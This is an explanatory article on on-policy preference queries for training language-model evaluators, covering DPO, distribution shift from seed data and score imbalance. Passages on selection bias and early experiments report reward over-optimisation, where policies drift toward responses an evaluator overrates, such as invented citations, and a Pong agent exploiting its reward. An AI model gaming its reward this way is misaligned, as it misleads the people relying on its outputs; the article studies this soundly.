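# On-policy preference queries and two faults of seed data: distribution shift and class imbalance

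## What is an on-policy preference query?

An on-policy preference query is a request for a costly judge to compare or score responses that the current version of a language model has generated. Developers make these requests after pretraining, when they turn a model that can continue any text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. For much of what they want at this stage, such as a clear summary or a helpful tone, nobody can write a rule that a program could check. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and developers can train a model on these judgments. The best-known family of methods for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

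Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over responses, and sampling from the policy means having it write a response. The *expert* is the source of judgements, either people or a strong model, and the *query budget* is the number of judgements the developer can ask for. This number is often far smaller than the number of examples that training could use. Many developers therefore use the expert's judgements to train a cheaper model, the *evaluator*, to imitate the expert and label the remaining examples. Some evaluators are reward models, which output only a number, while others are language models that write out a verdict.

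An evaluator built this way depends on the responses the expert judged. These responses can come from an existing dataset, or the policy can write them.

### One prompt from start to finish

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a simple version of the process in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*. They start with Llama-2 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, and about 3,000 exchanges from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings. They fine-tune the model by training it to reproduce the responses in the highly rated exchanges, and the fine-tuned model is the starting policy.

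A second, larger pool holds prompts without responses. The policy writes four responses to each prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why ice floats." One response might be clear and correct, another might be correct but far too technical, a third might break off halfway, and a fourth might claim that ice is heavier than water. The largest pool that Chen and colleagues use has 16,800 prompts, so the policy writes 67,200 responses.

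The expert, here a GPT model from OpenAI, scores a few of these responses. For each query, it receives a prompt, one response and a set of criteria, and returns a score from 0 to 5 with a short justification. With 1,700 queries, one of the query budgets in the paper, it scores about 2.5% of the responses, and for at least nine in ten prompts it scores none. Suppose it gives the technical answer about ice a 3.

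To make the evaluator, Chen and colleagues next fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained Llama-2 on the expert's output, so that it learns to write a justification and a score for a response, given the prompt and the criteria. The evaluator then scores all the responses that the expert skipped. For the ice prompt, it might give the clear answer a 5, the broken-off one a 2 and the false one a 1. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a *preference pair*, two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. They discard the two in the middle.

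Finally, the policy trains on the pairs, roughly one for each prompt in the pool, which completes one *round*. The updated policy could then start another round by writing new responses to the same prompts, but Chen and colleagues stop after one to isolate the effect of the queries.

The queries in this process are on-policy because the policy wrote the responses that the expert scored. If the expert had scored the OpenAssistant responses instead, the queries would have been off-policy, even with the same kind of evaluator and the same training method. Chen and colleagues also run that version for comparison.

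### From judgements to a training signal

Scores from 0 to 5 are only one format. Very often the expert says no more than which of two responses is better, and something has to turn these verdicts into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality r, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

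P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(a) is 2 and r(b) is 1, the gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the expert should prefer a in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap counts, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give about 73%. A Bradley-Terry reward therefore has meaning only relative to other rewards, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5, which is supposed to have meaning on its own.

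Developers train an evaluator on comparisons by adjusting it to make the collected verdicts as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the pairs. With the rewards above, this penalty is 0.31 if the expert preferred a and 1.31 if the expert preferred b.

The policy still has to learn from all this. In classical RLHF it does so by reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now known as DPO, that trains the policy on preference pairs directly. For each pair the loss is

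L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The symbols are as follows:

- x is the prompt, y_w the response marked as better (w for winning) and y_l the losing one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy under training gives to response y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the same response under a frozen reference policy, normally a copy of the starting policy.
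- σ is the sigmoid from above.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets. The larger it is, the more strongly training holds the policy near the reference.

Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, for every pair. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the difference between the logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

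The formula follows from the classical objective of maximising reward under a penalty for drift. This objective has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model for the update, but something must still mark one response in each pair as better. In the process of Chen and colleagues, the evaluator does this.

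### Who wrote the responses, and when

The DPO loss has no term for who wrote y_w or y_l, so a developer can train on pairs from any source. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use this property of a closely related loss to compare online and offline training that differ only in where the responses come from. The source still matters because it determines which responses the loss is averaged over. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, make the same point about their own related loss, where the training target for a given response is the same whoever wrote it, but the overall objective depends on which responses are in the data.

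Writers often conflate two distinctions. Preference data is *on-policy* if the current policy, or a very recent version of it, wrote the responses, and *off-policy* if a person, another model or an old version of the policy wrote them. It is *online* if it arrived during training and *offline* if it arrived before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call the two distinctions related but not identical, and all four combinations occur.

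Ready-made preference data are off-policy and offline. A developer downloads a public dataset, whose responses came from people or other models, and uses it unchanged for the whole DPO run.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses an on-policy, online loop. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, the expert marks the better one, and a DPO update on that batch produces the policy for the next round. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this at every training step, with a large language model as the expert.

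Data generated during training can also be off-policy. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes generating new samples while the model is still learning from earlier ones. This saves time, but the policy has changed by the time it trains on a given response. Replay also makes data off-policy. Cheng and colleagues train again on responses from earlier rounds, so each response is on-policy only in the round that produced it.

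Preference data can be both on-policy and offline, though the combination is unusual. The starting policy generates a single batch of responses, and the expert or an evaluator labels it before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO in this way, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents such a batch as a compromise that spares the developer from keeping a judge available throughout training. But the batch is on-policy only until the first update, after which a slightly different policy is learning from it, so Guo and colleagues class the rest of the training as off-policy. The four responses about ice are an example. The expert's query was on-policy when the expert answered it, but most of the DPO run that followed was, strictly speaking, off-policy.

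Some sources define "on-policy" more loosely. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), a guide to training data for robots, counts data as on-policy if the starting policy collected them, however old they are. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* allows data from a recent checkpoint, a copy of the model saved slightly earlier in training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) uses a matter of degree: the more recent the policy that supplied the samples for an update, the more on-policy the update. That seems the most useful definition, since a policy still writes much as it did before after ten small updates. The meaning of "online" varies too. Guo and colleagues use it only for training in which the current policy writes the responses and the feedback comes immediately, so their definition includes most of what "on-policy" means.

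### Training the evaluator and training the policy

The example used the policy's responses in two ways. The evaluator was trained on the responses that the expert scored, and the policy was then trained on the best and worst responses to each prompt. These uses are separable, and much of the research concerns only one of them.

In the online runs of Tang and colleagues, the policy trains on its own samples, but the evaluator that labels them was trained on a fixed preference dataset, the same one the offline runs train on directly. So only the policy's training is on-policy. Guo and colleagues describe training the evaluator on responses from another source as the most common practice in RLHF. Their own method trains no evaluator, because the large model judges every pair itself. The analysis of Kim and colleagues likewise assumes an expert who is always available and whose judgements follow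 the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Both works therefore concern the policy's training and do not address how to train an evaluator on a small budget. A developer could also do the reverse, training the evaluator on judgements of the policy's own responses, then having it label a stronger model's responses and training the policy on those.

A result about training the evaluator need not hold for training the policy, or the reverse. An evaluator has to be accurate on the responses it will score, while a policy has to become more likely to write good responses. The policy might learn a lot from an answer much better than any it would produce unaided, even if such answers are poor training data for an evaluator that will score only the policy's own responses. So evidence that policies improve faster on their own samples is not enough reason to spend the expert's time on those samples, and evidence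 of a better evaluator does not settle what the policy should train on.

### Seed data, class imbalance and distribution shift

*Seed data* are the small labelled dataset that exists before the policy has produced anything to judge. Chen and colleagues use the 3,000 OpenAssistant exchanges. Seed data typically contain prompts with good responses, because their first purpose is to show a pretrained model how to answer. Ratings are optional. If they are missing, a developer who wants to train an evaluator on the seed data has to use part of the query budget to get ratings from the expert.

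*Class imbalance* means some scores or outcomes are far more common in a training set than others. If each score from 0 to 5 counts as a class, a set of 600 responses with 100 in each class is balanced, and a set with 500 fives and a handful of each other score is badly imbalanced. The term describes only the labels, and a set can be imbalanced even if every score is correct. An evaluator trained on an imbalanced set has few examples of the rare scores to learn from.

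*Distribution shift* is a difference between the prompts and responses an evaluator was trained on and those it must judge. The prompts can shift if the seed data and the pool of unlabelled prompts come from different sources, as in Chen and colleagues' setup. Even when the prompts stay the same, the responses can shift if they come from a different source. Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift, the gap between the dataset's responses and the starting policy's, from a gradual shift, which grows as training changes the policy. Collecting judgements of the starting policy's own responses removes the initial shift in responses, but the gradual shift begins with the first update.

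## Why does an evaluator trained on seed data misjudge the current policy?

Before letting an evaluator label thousands of responses, developers usually test it on held-out data, which are examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. For an evaluator trained on seed data, this test measures agreement with the expert on seed responses. The policy's responses come from a different source, so high agreement on the seed responses guarantees very little about agreement on the policy's.

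### One error, two averages

Let e(x, y) be the evaluator's error on response y to prompt x, for instance the distance between its score and the score the expert would give. Assume for now that the prompts are the same everywhere. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the source of the seed data produces y, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy does. The two expected errors are

E_seed = average over prompts of Σ_y q(y | x) · e(x, y)

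E_policy = average over prompts of Σ_y π(y | x) · e(x, y)

The errors are identical in both lines, and only the weights differ. Training on seed data pushes down E_seed, while the developer needs a low E_policy. If the seed source can produce everything the policy writes, the second line is equal to

E_policy = average over prompts of Σ_y q(y | x) · [π(y | x) / q(y | x)] · e(x, y)

The ratio in brackets is large for responses that the policy writes often but that are rare in the seed data. An error on such a response hardly affects E_seed but dominates E_policy. If the policy produces a response that the seed source never does, the ratio is undefined and E_seed does not measure the error on that response.

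Suppose that only 1% of the seed responses resemble what the policy writes. On a scale from 0 to 5, the evaluator is off by 2 points on those and by 0.3 on the rest. Then E_seed is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.32, and E_policy is 2, about six times the error measured on held-out seed data. E_policy can be at most E_seed times the largest ratio, but here that bound is 0.32 × 100 = 32, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 5.

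Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, derives a different ceiling while arguing that audits of AI systems on fixed responses can miss faults in the systems' own responses. For any loss between 0 and L, such as the evaluator's error, the two averages differ by at most 2L times the total variation distance between the distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the example, the distance is at least 0.99, so the ceiling is at least 9.9, which is also too high to be useful. Razeghi also shows that the averages agree for every loss only if the two sources respond identically to almost every prompt.

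These are upper limits on the evaluator's error, so they don't prove that it will do badly. An evaluator built from a pretrained language model may well generalize to responses unlike the rated ones it was trained on, but a low error on seed data is only weak evidence that it does.

### Thirty useful labels

Chen and colleagues used a seed set of about 3,000 labelled responses. If we again assume that 1% of the responses in a set that size resemble the policy's, about 30 labels bear directly on judging the policy's responses. The other 2,970 still help teach the evaluator the output format and the general criteria. But an average over 30 noisy labels is ten times less precise than one over 3,000, and the evaluator has to learn much more than an average, because it must tell better responses of this kind from worse ones.

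The 30 relevant labels also have little influence on training, because they contribute 1% of the loss. If the developer holds out 300 seed responses as a test, about three will be relevant, so misjudging all three would barely change the result. Judging 300 of the policy's own responses would supply ten times as many relevant labels as the whole seed set.

The 1% is invented, and real figures are hard to interpret. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses one open model, Gemma-7B-it, as the source of training data for a smaller one, Gemma-2B-it, and reports an average KL divergence of 456.4 between them over 15,000 prompts. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to a response, so a typical ratio here is e^456. The paper also cites an RLHF run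 in which the average ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the starting policy's exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion.

The shift the evaluator faces is probably much smaller than these ratios suggest. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that models write in), so in a response of 300 tokens an average ratio of about 4.6 per token is enough to reach e^456. Two paraphrases can also be equally good even when a model assigns one a probability many orders of magnitude lower than the other, and the evaluator receives only the text, not these probabilities.

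Comparing errors may be fairer than comparing probabilities. In a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues divide a preference model's squared error on the comparisons that matter by its average squared error on the dataset, and take the largest ratio among the candidate models. They then divide this ratio by the number of comparisons, and the policy's possible shortfall grows with the square root of the result. If an evaluator is wrong only on the rare 1%, the ratio is 100, so 3,000 comparisons again count as 30.

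### Shift in prompts and shift in responses

So far the prompts have been the same in both averages. If they differ too, the ratio has two factors:

[p_pool(x) / p_seed(x)] · [π(y | x) / q(y | x)]

where p_pool and p_seed are the probabilities of a prompt in the unlabelled pool and in the seed data. Suppose the pool contains mathematics questions ten times as often as the seed data. Suppose also that the policy answers them with confident but broken derivations ten times as often as the people who wrote the seed responses. Such derivations are then a hundred times as common in the evaluator's work as in its training.

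If people write answers to the pool's prompts and the expert rates them, the first factor disappears, but the evaluator is still not trained on the policy's typical mistakes. If the policy answers the old seed prompts, the second factor disappears, but mathematics questions remain rare. An on-policy query on a prompt from the pool removes both factors, so if the evaluator then improves, the cause could be the new prompts, the new responses or both. Chen and colleagues' setup does not separate these causes. Razeghi's bound holds the prompts fixed, so it concerns only the responses.

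### The highest score is often a mistake

Developers use the evaluator's scores to select the highest-scored of several responses, which favours responses that the evaluator has overrated. Large errors therefore do more harm than they would if developers used only the average of the scores.

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error that is zero on average and unrelated to the quality. Suppose also that quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scored of four responses will then score about 1.46 points above the mean on average, with half of that (0.73 points) coming from quality and half from error. Now suppose the evaluator is less accurate and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, as they might on responses unlike the seed data. The top score rises to 2.30 points above the mean, but the response's true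 advantage falls to 0.46.

Likewise, the lowest-scored response tends to be one that the evaluator underrates. With the larger errors, the two responses in a preference pair like those of Chen and colleagues would appear 4.6 points apart but would really differ by about 0.9.

Rare but severe errors are even more dangerous. If one response in a hundred contains something the evaluator greatly overrates, such as an invented citation, and any such response outscores all others, the chance that one of them wins is about 4% among four samples and 63% among a hundred. Reinforcement learning increases this chance further, because it makes winning responses more likely in the next batch. Ye and colleagues describe this as reward over-optimisation. They explain that a finite dataset cannot support accurate estimates for every prompt and response, and that strong optimisation pushes the policy toward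 responses with unreliably high estimates, so its score rises while its real quality falls. The penalty for drift is partly meant to keep the policy where the evaluator is still reliable.

Labels on the policy's own responses should make these errors smaller, but any imperfect evaluator makes some, and selection will find them.

### What early experiments found

Researchers noticed this problem before RLHF was used to train chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks using comparisons of the agents' behaviour, which they normally collected throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score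 any, which produced extremely long volleys. They attributed this to the changing mix of situations an agent encounters as it learns, and concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with training.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) studied the question in language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four outputs. In the offline condition, all four came from the original model. In the online condition, people kept judging outputs from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. They gave distribution shift as the reason for collecting judgments online.

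The online data made almost no difference on two style tasks, which were to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies split the judges' votes 50 to 50 for cheerfulness and 52 to 48 for description. On summarization, with 60,000 labels each, judges preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%. The offline policy's summaries were also often inaccurate.

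Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need few labels because a pretrained model already recognises sentiment well. Length may matter too. The continuations were 24 tokens long, while the summaries were up to 75, which left more room for drift. In either case, distribution shift seems to matter little when the evaluator's task is easy.

The summarization result is weaker than its percentages suggest. Training runs varied a lot, and repeating them with human judges was expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one trained with 30,000. The judges also preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, apparently because the policy mostly copied whole sentences and the judges treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Fresh labels can bring an evaluator closer to the expert, but they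 also teach it the expert's shortcuts.

In both experiments, the early judgements were of the learner's own initial behaviour, so they were on-policy at first and became stale as the policy changed. The experiments therefore test the gradual shift, whereas seed data written by people would add an initial shift. Ziegler and colleagues compared finished policies, so their percentages do not measure how much accuracy the offline reward model had lost on the policy's later responses.

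### Must an evaluator be accurate everywhere?

A small query budget is not enough to make the evaluator accurate on every kind of response, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is also the wrong goal. They study simulated control, where an agent stores its past behaviour in a buffer and an overseer compares pairs of short segments from it. Earlier methods chose the segments expected to be most informative for the reward model, such as those on which several reward models disagreed, but these methods often did little better than choosing at random.

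Their explanation starts with a toy problem in which an agent has to travel across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit in each direction per step. The overseer answers eight queries, each comparing two five-step segments. When the learner chose segments at random or by disagreement, most came from regions that the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did not help the agent with the part of the route it was learning. Segments from the agent's most recent behaviour led to faster progress. The resulting reward function differed from the true one, which was closeness to the goal, but it guided the agent better because it penalised detours more strictly.

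Hu and colleagues support this with a bound. Suppose the learned reward is off by at most ε on average over the situations and actions that the current policy produces, and the learner's estimate of long-run value adds a further error of at most α. Then the estimated value of the policy's behaviour is off by at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. Errors in places the policy never visits do not appear. Small errors still add up over time, and with γ at 0.99, as in most of their setup, an average reward error of 0.01 permits a value error of 1. The bound also covers only the valuation of what the policy already does. To improve, a policy has to find out whether something it rarely does would be better, and accuracy on its present habits does not guarantee that.

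The remedy, which is easy to implement, is to draw queries at random from a small buffer of recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Hu and colleagues tested it on nine tasks, six in locomotion and three in manipulating doors and drawers. They compared their method with two that choose queries by disagreement: PEBBLE, which theirs builds on, and SURF, which extends PEBBLE by also learning from pairs the overseer has not labelled. A script stood in for the overseer and always chose the segment with the higher true reward. The table gives final means and standard deviations over five runs, in points for locomotion and as success percentages for manipulation.

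| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | Hu and colleagues | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
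| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

The new method has the highest mean of the three in every row and also leads in six further comparisons with larger or smaller budgets. With 60 queries on the walking task, for example, it scores 672 points, compared with 544 for SURF and 205 for PEBBLE. But the ranges overlap widely, and on the door and drawer tasks its lead over PEBBLE is small compared with the variation between runs.

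The full method also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled segment into many shorter ones, so the table cannot show how much the choice of queries contributed. In separate runs on three of the tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's choice of queries, and the agent learned considerably faster. They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history, hoping to find high-reward behaviour there, but performance fell. They report these results as learning curves, without figures for the size of the gain or loss. In a small trial with 100 judgements from two people instead of the script, the full method again beat PEBBLE.

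It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Every segment in these tasks came from some version of the agent, whereas seed responses often come from another source, which should make the evaluator's errors worse. But a language-model evaluator starts with general knowledge that a small reward network lacks, so it may judge more accurately outside its training data. Chen and colleagues test this more directly on language models.

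There is also evidence that fixed data can be enough. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took all their queries from an existing dataset of behaviour in control tasks and trained agents offline on the same dataset. The agents learned tasks that the data never explicitly showed. But the benchmarks were selected or designed to suit reward learning, and the queries came from the same dataset as the policy's training, which is not the case for a language policy that writes new responses in every round.

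### Accuracy near a moving policy

An evaluator that needs to be accurate only near the current policy needs new labels whenever that policy changes. Hu and colleagues' results show signs of this. On some of the harder tasks, including both quadruped tasks, their agent at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but it stalled after the queries stopped. When the overseer kept answering throughout training, the agent often stayed ahead for longer.

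The advantage of querying recent trajectories also depends on the size of the buffer they are drawn from. On the quadruped running task, the advantage disappeared when the buffer held 50 trajectories instead of ten, presumably because many of the 50 came from earlier versions of the policy. Very small buffers did not always help either, since their segments can be too similar for a comparison to provide much information.

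An expert who judges only a single batch of trajectories cannot judge behaviour that has not yet occurred. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers robot policies toward behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces. In one experiment, a user wanted the robot to lift an object higher while carrying it. Over three rounds, with 50 newly judged trajectories in each, the maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. The method has no separate evaluator, so the experiment does not show how quickly one becomes outdated. However, an evaluator trained only on the first 50 trajectories would have had to judge lifts far higher than those it had learned from.

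### Would comparing responses directly help?

The error may come partly from the kind of evaluator used. A reward model scores one response at a time, whereas a *preference model* takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference model depends much less than a reward model does on where its training responses came from.

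The reason is that the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose that across a population of judges, response A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No three numbers can reproduce this circle, so a reward model has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on which comparisons it sees most:

- If A, B and C are equally common, each wins half its comparisons overall. The best-fitting rewards are equal, and the model predicts a tie between A and B.
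- If nearly all responses are A or B, the model fits that comparison and correctly predicts that A wins two times in three.
- If nearly all responses are C, the model places A and B by how each fares against C. B usually beats C and A usually loses to it, so the model predicts that B beats A in 80% of comparisons, although A really wins 67% of them.

Only the policy that supplied the responses differs across the three cases. The judges are the same, and the amount of data can be unlimited. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit the preferences exactly, there is another sampling policy, able to produce the same responses, for which the best reward model is different. A preference model can fit each pair separately, so its best prediction is a two-in-three chance that A is preferred to B, however often the pair occurs. The researchers conclude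 that developers could keep a preference model from one round to the next and add new data to it, whereas a reward model would need to be learned again.

The argument that an ideal preference model does not depend on the sampling policy assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent every preference exactly, and training responses that include everything the model will later compare. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, an ideal reward model is equally independent of the sampling policy. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data, a preference model will also be more accurate where it has more examples. But the main problem with seed data is that it has too few examples of responses like the current policy's. If only 30 of 3,000 labels concern such responses, a preference model has only those 30 to learn from, just as a reward model does.

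The argument is also limited to rewards fitted to comparisons. An evaluator that learns absolute scores, like that of Chen and colleagues, is still affected by scarcity. It avoids this compromise because each response has a fixed target that other responses in the data do not change.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues lend the idea some support. They trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting model and the same comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench, a public benchmark for evaluators. The training data contained little mathematics or code. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, the preference model was right 80.7% of the time and the reward model 74.2% when both started from Gemma-2B-it. When both started from LLaMA3-8B-it, the figures were 94.8% and 87.8%. In chat and safety, the two kinds of model differed by less than two percentage points, so the preference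 models had the largest advantage where training data were scarcest. But RewardBench uses fixed responses, so this is mainly a test of unfamiliar prompts. The preference models may also have done better simply because seeing two solutions side by side makes errors easier to spot.

Munos and colleagues also trained summarization policies with both kinds of evaluator. A large language model judge preferred their best policy to the one trained on a reward model in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that this result doesn't show which approach is better, because it depends on how well each evaluator was trained.

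## Why do seed scores bunch at the top, and what does that do to an evaluator?

Developers choose seed responses as examples for a model to imitate, so most are good. OpenAssistant has several human-written replies to many of its prompts, ranked by people. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 of these replies, all ranked first. Such replies are sensible for teaching a model to answer, but an evaluator trained on them would have almost no failures to learn from.

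Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they had GPT score their seed data, roughly 3,000 OpenAssistant exchanges, to train an evaluator. The scores were so skewed toward the top that a training set with equal numbers of each score had only 200 examples. If all six scores from 0 to 5 occurred, that is about 33 of each, so the rarest score probably made up little more than 1% of the seed set.

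The grader can add to the skew. Yuan and colleagues wanted their model to act as its own judge, so they also built examples of judging from OpenAssistant prompts with several ranked replies. The dataset has no scores out of 5, so a fine-tuned Llama 2 generated them, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human rankings. Many replies still got a 4, even though the examples included lower-ranked ones. The scoring instructions may be partly responsible. Under them, a helpful and well-organised reply gets a 4 even if it could be slightly better, and only an impeccable one gets a 5, so most competent replies would get a 4.

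### How the proportions get into a score

Suppose an evaluator only has to decide whether a response is good or bad. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is good:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(evidence | good) / P(evidence | bad)

If 90% of the seed responses are good, the odds that a response is good start at 9 to 1. Suppose a response contains an unsupported claim, and such claims are three times as common in bad responses as in good ones. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the evaluator gives a 75% chance that the response is good. That is correct for a response from the seed data. But if only half of the policy's responses are good, the odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 3, so the correct answer is 25%. An evaluator that assumes the seed proportions will call a response bad only if the evidence favours "bad" by more than 9 to 1.

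Training rewards an evaluator for learning these proportions. Its penalty on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If it ignores the response and always gives a 90% chance of "good", its average penalty on the seed data is only 0.33. On a balanced set, the best it can do without using the response is 0.69. The evaluator therefore has less to gain on the skewed set from learning to tell good responses from bad ones.

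Something similar happened with ToolRM, a family of evaluators for tool calls (the requests that language models send to other software). In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) first trained an evaluator to score each response separately. It learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in its training data instead of analysing the responses, which limited its performance on unfamiliar tasks. They then switched to comparing pairs of responses.

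### The ranking usually survives

Suppose the policy writes a second response to the same prompt, and the evidence favours "good" by 3 to 1. With the seed proportions, its odds of being good are 27 to 1, or 96%. With equal proportions, they are 3 to 1, or 75%. The second response scores higher than the first either way, because changing the proportions multiplies both responses' odds by the same factor. A developer needs only the best and worst responses to a prompt to build a preference pair, so changing the proportions alone does no harm. The change would matter if the developer compared scores with a fixed threshold, for instance to drop every prompt whose best response is probably bad.

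When more than two scores are possible, however, skewed training data can change how an evaluator ranks responses. Suppose one response makes a bold claim that would earn it a 5 if true and a 0 if false, and the evidence fits either case equally well. Another response is certain to earn a 3. If fives and zeros are equally common in the training data, the bold response has an expected score of 2.5 and ranks second. If fives are nine times as common, its expected score is 4.5 and it ranks first. An evaluator trained on data skewed towards high scores would therefore favour risky responses over safe ones.

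These calculations assume that bad seed responses resemble the policy's bad responses and that only their share differs. If people's bad responses are mostly too short and the policy's are fluent but false, the evaluator also faces distribution shift and may also rank responses incorrectly.

An evaluator can also look accurate across a dataset and still be bad at ranking responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27, because much of the agreement was about which prompts had received good answers overall. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved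 only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. So developers who use an evaluator to build pairs should test how well it ranks responses to the same prompt.

Recalculating the scores can correct wrong proportions but not a shortage of bad examples. With perhaps 33 responses scored 1 and 33 scored 2, an evaluator has few examples to learn the difference from, yet it has to find the worst response to every prompt. Held-out seed data may not reveal this weakness. If 90% of the seed responses are good, an evaluator that calls every response good is right 90% of the time but never identifies a bad one.

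### When every response gets a 5

An evaluator that writes whole numbers normally outputs its most probable score, and skewed training data can make that the same score for nearly every response. In the example, the two responses had a 75% and a 96% chance of being good. An evaluator that can only answer "good" or "bad" would call both good. If its training data had equal proportions of good and bad responses, it would call the first bad and the second good. The probabilities still rank the two responses correctly, but the ranking is lost when the evaluator outputs only the most probable score.

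Ties can eliminate a lot of data. Suppose an evaluator gives 80% of responses a 5 and each of the other five scores to 4%. If its scores are independent, 41% of prompts get a 5 on all four responses and produce no pair. If the six scores were equally common, all four responses would tie for only about one prompt in 200. Both rates would probably be higher in practice, since responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality.

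Yuan and colleagues discard tied pairs. They also make ties rarer by sampling three judgements of each response and averaging the scores, so scores can differ by as little as a third of a point. Chen and colleagues also average three judgements.

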